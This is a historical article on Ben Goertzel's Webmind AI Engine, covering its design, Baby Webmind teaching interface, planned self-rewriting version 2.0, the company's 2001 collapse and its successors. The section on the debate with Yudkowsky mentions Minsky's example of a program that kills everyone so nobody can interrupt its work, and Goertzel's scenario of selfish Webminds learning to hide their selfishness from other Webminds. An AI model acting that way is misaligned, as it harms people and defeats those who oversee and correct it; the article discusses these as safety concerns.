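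The 1998 design also used evolution to ground concepts in the program's own experience. The program could learn from texts how people use the word "two" with other words, but it also needed to connect the word with things like the two people currently logged on or the two kinds of file it was reading. Each agent could report on its own state, and special nodes evolved small logical rules that combined these reports, in search of ones that matched a concept. Such a rule might pick out the data series that came from volatile markets, or the texts that were long novels. Reasoning could then extend a grounded concept to subjects the program had never experienced. If the program had learned what "big" meant in financial data, it could make some sense of "a big upheaval in the Japanese government".

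To score a grounding for "two", the program needs examples of people using the word correctly in situations it can also observe. News stories seldom provide these, because the program can read about the situation but cannot examine it. This is one reason the team later wanted to teach the program directly.

The 2001 design also created concepts in simpler ways. Fusion combined two important nodes into a new one, so "bank" and "Asia" might become a concept for Asian banks. Fission divided a node into parts, so "Java" might become an island and a programming language. Another process combined existing links into new CompoundRelationNodes. Goertzel compared these processes loosely to reproduction, with the rest of the system providing natural selection. Most combinations would probably be useless, so the program's creativity depended on how little computation it needed to reject them.

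### From an unmet goal to a new procedure

The team neglected action until the later stages of the project. The 1998 program had one main goal, to give meaningful answers to questions from people and other programs. By 2001 its three basic goals were to make users happy, keep memory use away from the danger level and create new information. A separate process created further goals that either served these three or generalized them. The AI Engine acted on a goal by running schemas, small programs made of nodes and links.

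Suppose memory kept running short whenever the program read a large batch of news. To recognize this situation, the program used the TimeServer, which recorded everything the program perceived and did, and another process that grouped these records into contexts, such as "reading a large batch of news". The schema learning process then looked for important goals that the program was failing to meet in important contexts, and would choose the goal of keeping enough memory free in this one.

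Next, the program would use inference to judge whether any existing schema could solve the problem. If none was good enough, it would create new ones at random from parts that had helped with similar goals in similar contexts. One new schema might pause the reading, and another might delete old nodes. The program would select pairs of the more promising schemas, cross them over and mutate them. A successful descendant might pause the reading, delete unimportant nodes and then continue. The program would run this schema when the context came up again and, if it helped, reward it, making it more likely to run in the future. If the schema was used often, the program could also convert it into a faster but less flexible form, much as practice makes a human skill automatic.

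Goertzel called schema learning "perhaps the trickiest task" for the cognitive core. Inference is an attractive way to score schemas because running every candidate would be slow, and some could do damage. But inference needs relevant knowledge, which a new mind lacks, and it becomes weaker over long chains. Under Wang's deduction formula, a chain of six premises, each with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, gives a conclusion with a confidence of only 0.53. A single trial of the schema would give 0.5, so for a procedure with many steps, a long chain of inference may be worth little more than one trial.

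### Language from texts, rules and KNOW

At first the team hoped the program would learn language by finding patterns in texts. In the 1998 design, general methods for forming categories were supposed to discover both parts of speech and kinds of meaning, such as "house" or "action". Neural network methods would then use context to refine the links between words. Goertzel acknowledged that learning from texts alone "didn't work very well", and around 1999 he considered language the biggest problem in developing the AI Engine.

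The team turned to databases of explicit rules written by linguists. These worked well enough for some purposes, but Goertzel would accept built-in rules only if the program could adapt them through its own learning. The 2001 design therefore combined rules, statistics and experience. Its grammar gave each word features, such as its part of speech and whether it was singular or plural. Two words or phrases could combine only if their features were compatible, so the grammar would accept "these banks" but reject "these bank". The AI Engine stored these features in a special type of CompoundRelationNode so that its other thinking processes could work on grammar too.

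People could avoid English altogether by using KNOW, a formal language the team designed to match the AI Engine's nodes and links. In KNOW, Goertzel wrote "John gives the book to Mary" as:

`[give John Mary book1 (1.0 0.9)]`

Here "give" is a link, and John, Mary and book1 are nodes. A second statement records that book1 inherits from "book", which identifies the object Mary received as a book. If the numbers in parentheses are frequency and confidence, as in NARS, all the evidence supports the statement and is equivalent to nine observations. AI Engines were also meant to use KNOW to communicate with one another.

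The team planned to write common-sense facts and some schemas in KNOW by hand. This resembled Cyc, a long-running project to encode common sense in formal logic, which Goertzel thought had given up on building an autonomous mind. He distinguished the AI Engine from Cyc by its use of encoded knowledge, which he thought could speed up learning from experience but never replace it.

### Teaching Baby Webmind

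Difficulties with language convinced the team that a complete AI Engine would begin as an infant, and that people would have to teach it. They called this untaught mind Baby Webmind, and gave the teaching interface the same name. Baby Webmind's first world was a collection of computer files. The program could perceive files, directories and web addresses, and perform several dozen basic operations on them. The teacher and the program could both see and change this world, so they would have something to talk about.

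The interface had a chat window and buttons for reward and punishment, which ideally would let the teacher vary the amount. Teachers could enter their own emotions on several scales, and the program displayed the importance of some of its FeelingNodes, the nodes that stood for its emotions. Goertzel admitted that this was crude, because the program's feelings were supposed to be spread across the whole network. But he thought it allowed at least as much emotional exchange as e-mail with emoticons.

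The program's main goal was to be happy. Its happiness would increase when the people interacting with it were happy, when it discovered interesting things, and when a teacher pressed the reward button to give it tokens. Goertzel expected these sources of happiness to change as the program matured, as they do in humans. At first the team would make the changes by hand, through experiment, but the process could become automatic once many people were teaching many Webminds.

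Baby Webmind was supposed to understand human life by analogy with its own. Goertzel expected that if someone talked to it about moving to a new house, it would think of moving a file from one directory to another, and that it would liken eating to reading a text and breaking it into parts. He called this a conjecture, and the team had not yet got this part of the system working. The analogies capture some of the structure of these events. A file, like a person who moves house, stays the same while its location changes. But the file analogy leaves out feelings such as missing old neighbors, so a program that relied on it would need to learn from people where it stops holding.

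### Too symbolic, and too little to perceive

Critics who found the design too symbolic doubted that a mind could come from explicit nodes, links and logic. Goertzel pointed to its networks of evolving procedures and argued that the AI Engine could do anything a less symbolic system could. The procedure networks could all be translated into the terms the program used for reasoning. He saw this as an advantage, and thought evolving procedures and reasoning fitted together more smoothly in the AI Engine than they probably do in the brain.

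The translation is useful if it lets the program reason about evolved procedures, as schema learning required. But a procedure can be easy to translate and still hard to understand. An evolved network of several hundred AND and OR operators is already a logical formula, yet working out what it will do in a new situation may take as much effort as running it. The reply is therefore stronger for small schemas than for the large networks that people usually have in mind when they ask for a less symbolic system.

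Other critics thought that text and numbers were too limited for a mind to learn from. Goertzel conceded that the AI Engine might eventually need eyes and ears, and he thought the design could handle images and sound if computers became powerful enough. But he regarded the objection as "plain old anthropomorphism". He argued that the Internet contained an enormous amount of data, and that connecting numbers with texts could do for the AI Engine what connecting sight with sound does for people.

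His comparison fits financial news quite well, because a fall in share prices and a report about it are two views of the same event, like seeing and hearing a door slam. Most texts have no matching data. A program that reads a novel has no series of numbers showing what the characters are doing, and more novels would not provide one. Baby Webmind's files were a better answer to the objection than the size of the Internet, because with them the program could act, see the result and hear a person describe it. But this world of files was very small, so the program would have to learn nearly everything else about human life through analogy and reasoning.

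## What was planned and how much was finished

### Targets for versions 1.0 and 2.0

The team expected Baby Webmind to grow into AI Engine 1.0, the first version it would call intelligent. In April 2001 Goertzel listed six abilities that this version should have:

- conversing in simple English, to share its conclusions and gather information, without pretending to be human
- learning what people and other AI systems prefer, and finding information to suit them
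- communicating with other AI Engines in KNOW
- writing files of its insights and discoveries, in KNOW or simple English
- reporting on its own state, and adjusting its own settings to achieve its other goals
- predicting economic, financial, political and consumer data from numbers and news

He thought version 1.0 would be "significantly stupider than humans overall", though smarter in many particular fields. The list included no target scores, and the team had no IQ test for the program. The team would consider the program a success if most intelligent people, including computer scientists, found it intelligent and self-aware. Leaving the fifth ability until the end was awkward, because finding good settings turned out to be one of the main obstacles to finishing version 1.0.

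Version 2.0 would understand its own source code and repeatedly rewrite it to become more intelligent. Goertzel regarded this as a case of schema learning, since the whole AI Engine is one large procedure. The program would need strategies for long mathematical inferences, which he thought people could teach it through a series of increasingly hard problems. It would also need a useful representation of its own Java code. The team's friends at Supercompilers LLC had worked out how to turn Java code into a map of the states a running program passes through.

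To understand why programmers had written the code as they did, the program would have to know the theory of algorithms as well as what the code does. Goertzel suspected that scientific papers were harder for a machine to read than their formal style suggests, so he wanted people to write out the theory in Mizar, a formal language for mathematics. He said the team would have started on this at once with unlimited staff. Version 2.0 also depended on schema learning, and the team's experience with small schemas had already given Goertzel an idea of how hard it would be for the program to improve the biggest one.

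Goertzel also planned for clusters of AI servers, each a separate mind, to supply intelligence to commercial websites and pass background work to ordinary computers through Webworld. He borrowed the computer scientist Valentin Turchin's idea of a metasystem transition, which is roughly the point at which a whole comes to dominate its parts. A cell in an animal, for instance, is best understood as part of the animal, unlike a single-celled organism, which makes sense by itself. Goertzel bet that the Internet would pass this point within ten years, and that people would later fuse with it into a "global brain". He did not say how anyone could measure whether the transition had happened.

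### The disagreement with Yudkowsky

Goertzel expected people to build a fairly intelligent program and then teach it about programming. It would practice on simple programs and begin to improve itself only after gaining real experience as a software engineer. He thought the rise from there to superhuman intelligence would take a few years, not minutes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought an AI could grow smarter much faster than Goertzel expected. He was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that he and Brian Atkins had founded to help bring about superhuman intelligence and make sure it was good for humanity. In a mailing-list message, *Re: 'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky (2000) described Goertzel as imagining an AI that grows smarter slowly and still works within a human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more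 likely, or at least that it made sense to "overdesign" for one. The second argument is easier to accept, because someone who thinks a rapid rise is unlikely can still want a design that would survive it.

Goertzel was more relaxed about safety. In a message of October 1, 2000, which Atkins (2000) forwarded to another list in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, he said he had no big concerns about AI becoming evil by itself and worried more about evil people using it. He argued that an AI on the Internet would not grow up among predators and prey, and would succeed by being useful to people. This argument does not address the harm an AI could do without aggressive instincts. Yudkowsky's message mentions an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a program asked to settle a mathematical conjecture kills everyone so that nobody can interrupt its work.

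Goertzel's message also included part of a forthcoming book, in which he discussed how selfishness could spread in a society of Webminds. He wanted each Webmind to become happier when the others were happy, and said that simulations supported his view that this would make the whole community more intelligent. But a selfish Webmind among compassionate ones would have an advantage, and people who noticed this would introduce more selfish ones. He rejected a central authority because nobody owns the Internet. The remaining option was ostracism, where compassionate Webminds would refuse to deal with selfish ones. Selfish Webminds would then learn to hide signs of selfishness, and some compassionate ones would show them by accident. Goertzel still expected things to turn out well because Webminds could adapt quickly, but by his own account, the population could become selfish even if each Webmind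 was designed to be compassionate.

Yudkowsky's answer to the safety problem was "Friendly AI", a system that stays friendly to humans however often it rewrites the rest of itself. He recalled in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal* (Yudkowsky, 2001) that after he visited Webmind, Goertzel asked him how to build this into the company's design. Yudkowsky wrote a paper with diagrams in about a week, but the company closed immediately afterward and he lost his test case. Goertzel's interest seems to have been sincere. In an endorsement at the front of *Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

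In June 2002, Goertzel and Yudkowsky were still arguing, by then about whether an AI would find code or human language easier to master. Yudkowsky expected code to come first, because a program can experiment with code quickly and without knowing anything about the outside world. Goertzel (2002), in *RE: Seed AI*, replied that code demands much more complex inference, which is why most people cannot program, while most everyday language requires broad knowledge but fairly simple thinking. They agreed that an AI able to rewrite itself before it had learned much from people might progress faster from human-level intelligence to something far beyond it, but Goertzel thought Yudkowsky's approach very unlikely to work in the foreseeable future.

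### Building the engine

All of these forecasts depended on version 1.0 being finished. Goertzel began writing the first Java code in April 1997, and in September his college friend Ken Silverman, one of the six co-founders, took over most of the programming. Seed money in early 1998 paid for specialists, including the computational linguist Karin Verspoor and Anton Kolonin, who had been working in Novosibirsk on his own project, also called Webmind. Another co-founder, the psychology professor Jeff Pressing, contributed many of the methods for numerical data.

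The early version soon found correlations between trends in the news and movements in the markets. But making it work across many machines was more tedious than the team had expected, and a small collection of agents was not enough. Goertzel now thought a really smart system would need billions of agents.

In 1999 the team shifted its work from the framework connecting the agents to the agents themselves. It divided the system into modules for reasoning, language, evolutionary learning and the "psyche", which dealt with feelings and goals. As the modules began to work together, Goertzel recalled, "we thought we were almost there". But the agents' growing complexity put too much strain on the underlying code, and after a difficult debate the team decided to rewrite the core from scratch.

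Goertzel gave this job to the Brazilian office, a politically hard decision. The office had grown up around Cassio Pennachin, who was a 21-year-old student in Belo Horizonte in 1998 when he answered an online job ad and offered to work free for a month. His first task was to fix some of Goertzel's code for evolving agents. American programmers came to routinely send code to Brazil and get back, a few days later, a better program with few of their original lines. At one point 60 of the company's 130 employees worked in the Brazilian office. The Brazilian staff and the American veterans built the new engine between the fall of 1999 and early 2000.

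The team spent much of 2000 on schemas and on Baby Webmind, and then no longer wanted to add new kinds of agent. Goertzel took this as a sign that the design was complete. He wrote that he could open any psychology textbook and explain how the design accounted for each aspect of the mind in it. The lack of new ideas was weak evidence of completeness, though, because the team could not yet run the design at a useful speed and so had few chances to find out what was missing. By the end of the year the programmers had written nearly all the code, and Goertzel again believed they were close to their goal.

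### Version 0.5 and its faults

At the start of 2001 the team completed AI Engine 0.5, the first version with all the modules working together across many machines. It had more than 750,000 lines of Java, and Goertzel put its size at millions of nodes and billions of links. It needed many machines because even at only 40 bytes each, a billion links would fill 40 gigabytes, far more memory than a PC had at the time.

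The program was also hundreds of times too slow to teach seriously. If a teacher can wait two seconds for a reply, a program 300 times too slow would take ten minutes. A child learning to talk at that pace would have only a few dozen exchanges a day.

The other fault was the number of parameters. Hundreds of them controlled such things as how speculative the inferences were, what sort of associations the program formed and how the machines shared work, and many affected one another. Simulated evolution alone had about half a dozen. Six parameters with five possible values each give 15,625 combinations, and testing them all at one an hour would take nearly two years. Even a more efficient search needs many trials, and the program was too slow to run them. The team was also still finding bugs while it tuned the parameters, so a bad result could come from a wrong value or a bug.

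Goertzel at first feared that the system would need another complete rebuild. Then one of the Brazilian engineers rewrote the most critical parts of the cognitive core in about 5,000 lines of C, which gives programmers closer control of memory than Java. The rewrite began the planned move from general structures to specialized ones. Most of the Java would remain, for jobs such as balancing work between machines and reading files. Citing the team's experiments, Goertzel expected the design changes to make the system faster by several orders of magnitude. Most of that speedup would have to come from the specialized structures, because the change of language alone was expected to give a much smaller gain.

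A few months later, in mid-2001, the Real AI Institute, a nonprofit that Goertzel and the remaining team set up after the closure, announced that it was "starting over" in a mixture of C and Java. After two months it had replicated about a third of the core AI parts of the old engine. The 5,000 lines were real progress, but evidently not a nearly finished replacement.

### What the program could do

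By April 2001 the team had designed all of version 1.0 and written code for nearly all of it. It had tested and tuned individual modules, but version 0.5, which ran them together, was too slow for thorough tests. The abilities that would have made the engine a general learner were the least tested. The team had only some practical experience with schema learning, and Baby Webmind could not yet learn language through its own actions, though Goertzel thought this might work "in a few months".

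The best evidence of the engine's ability came from finance. The company reported that adding news to its market predictions improved trading results in five markets, often threefold, in tests that did not fully use the engine's reasoning or language. The reported gains are much stronger evidence of a good trading program than of general intelligence, because the engine handled only the text while separate software analyzed the numbers. The team later found that a simpler system could analyze the text just as well, and built its Market Predictor product without the full engine.

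When Webmind Inc. announced that bankruptcy was extremely likely, it said the Market Predictor was running a small hedge fund and had made "a healthy profit" during the market turmoil. The company did not disclose the fund's returns, and admitted that the fund still needed a more substantial track record. The predictor had been nearly impossible to sell. Goertzel complained that the field had too many frauds, and too many clever people fooling themselves, for investors to believe anyone.

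In 1999 the team used the Market Predictor to choose the best messages from financial message boards, on the theory that messages useful for prediction would be worth reading. The experiment failed, showing that a good forecast can have little to do with understanding. If a hundred people wrote on the same day that Microsoft was terrible, their messages could help predict the share price, but nobody wanted to read all hundred.

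The team then built the Webmind Classification System, which sorted documents into categories such as sports and medicine, or messages into "bullish" and "bearish". It used pieces of the AI Engine's code along with other methods. The engine itself helped indirectly, through a technique called rule exportation. It found relationships between words and concepts in a set of documents and exported them as a kind of thesaurus, which a smaller, faster product could use to index texts. This was a sensible way to get some value from a slow program, and people used the results. One customer, NetCurrents, published daily reports of opinion about companies on the Internet.

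Goertzel said the Classification System was 98% accurate, while other products managed 40 to 60%. He did not say which products or documents he meant, or how many categories there were. The number of categories matters because random guessing is right half the time with two equally common categories and a tenth of the time with ten. His two long accounts from April 2001 contain no transcript of a conversation with the program and no test that an outsider had repeated. Readers could have learned more about Baby Webmind's intelligence from a short conversation with it, even a poor one, than from the sales figures or accuracy claims.

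### "Three quarters finished"

The company ran out of money before the team could settle these questions. An overseas media firm had promised a large investment in the summer of 2000. After eight months of negotiation, it pulled out while arranging to wire the money. Part of a replacement deal fell through when an investor became involved in a minor scandal. Webmind Inc. closed on April 2, 2001. The Brazilian staff, who had been working long hours with little idea that the company was in danger, got the news by e-mail.

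A week later Goertzel called the AI Engine "a wonderful ¾ finished thinking machine". He compared the team to engineers who have built the first rocket and only need to put on the nosecone, though they also have to rework the ignition so that it does not explode. Three quarters is plausible as a share of the code the team intended to write, but it is a much less reliable measure of progress toward intelligence, because the remaining quarter included making the program hundreds of times faster, setting its parameters and teaching it. By his own account, Goertzel had twice before thought the project was nearly finished. After the first occasion the team rewrote the core, and after the second it discovered that version 0.5 was too slow to teach.

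His forecasts of completion went back further. The 2008 blog post *webmind is terrible thing to waste* quotes his promise to put a prototype on his website in mid-1997. The dates from 2001 do not agree well with one another.

| Source | What would be ready | When |
|---|---|---|
| Webmind Inc., announcing likely bankruptcy | The complete AI Engine | Mid-2002, the date planned before the collapse |
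| Goertzel, April 2001 | Version 1.0 | In 18 to 24 months, if the team found funding |
| Real AI Institute, mid-2001 | A baby Webmind on its public website | End of March 2002, if donations came in |

The last two dates depended on money, so missing them would not show that the design was wrong. The forecasts for self-rewriting code changed even more. In the book excerpt that Goertzel posted in October 2000, the estimate was "a decade or so". Six months later he expected it within about two years of version 1.0, although version 0.5 had meanwhile turned out to be far too slow.

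Inside the company, the engineers closest to the AI Engine thought it ridiculous to stop at this point, while some people further away resented the time and money it had used. But two technical employees who left to build their own thinking machines found the engine too complicated and wanted to try something simpler. One of them gave himself three months. According to the 2008 blog post, which was harsher, the company's promises "never came close to being realized", though Goertzel may simply have been years ahead of the necessary computing power. That assessment is based on the promises and the vanished online demonstration, so it is better evidence about what the company delivered than about the design.

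Goertzel took two of the critics' objections seriously. One was that the engine had too many parameters and would take forever to get working, which he admitted was "a bit of a worry". His answer was to tune each module separately and use those values as a starting point for the whole engine. In the team's experience, the best values for a module alone were usually at least acceptable when it worked with others. This makes it easier to find good values for the whole engine, but modules that share nodes and processor time can still interfere with one another in ways that separate tests would not reveal.

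The other objection was that the design was about right but computers were not yet powerful enough. That scared him a little too, though he thought the available hardware, with help from Webworld, would be enough for a fairly smart program. Improving the software was certainly quicker than waiting for faster computers. If computers double in speed every 18 months, it takes about 12 years for a program that is 300 times too slow to become fast enough through hardware alone.

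### From Webmind to Hyperon

At its peak, 45 people worked on the AI Engine, and fewer than half of them joined the Real AI Institute. The institute asked for $500,000 to support Goertzel, Wang and 12 engineers and scientists in Brazil for a year. Goertzel was also looking for commercial funding. In June, *Cognitive Bioscience* (Goertzel, 2001) presented a business plan for a company of about a dozen former Webmind staff, who would use their AI technology to analyze data on genes and proteins.

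The main successor was Novamente, a new system that still used schema learning and stored goals as nodes. In March 2002, the month when the institute had hoped to launch Baby Webmind, Goertzel drafted a design with a goal node called MaximizeFriendliness in *Novamente goal system*. He described it as very close to Yudkowsky's idea of friendliness, so the exchange with Yudkowsky had influenced the design even though the Friendly Webmind was never built. By 2007 he was working on self-improving AI avatars, which are characters with bodies in a virtual world (Reason 2007). They would have much more to see and do than Baby Webmind had in its directories of files.

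OpenCog followed in 2008 as an open-source project that drew on Novamente's code. It kept the network of nodes and links, with numbers for the strength, confidence and importance of each relation. Hyperon, a later redesign of OpenCog, has its own programming language, MeTTa, and stores programs in the same network as knowledge. A program can therefore inspect and change other programs, or itself, without the translation from Java that version 2.0 of the AI Engine would have needed. A system that can change its own code still needs a way to find the changes that would make it more intelligent, which was the harder part of the problem in 2001.

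Goertzel has since moved closer to Yudkowsky on how fast AI will advance. In a later interview with Liron Shapira, *dr ben goertzel vs liron shapira*, he predicted human-level AI in 2029 and superintelligence within months after that.
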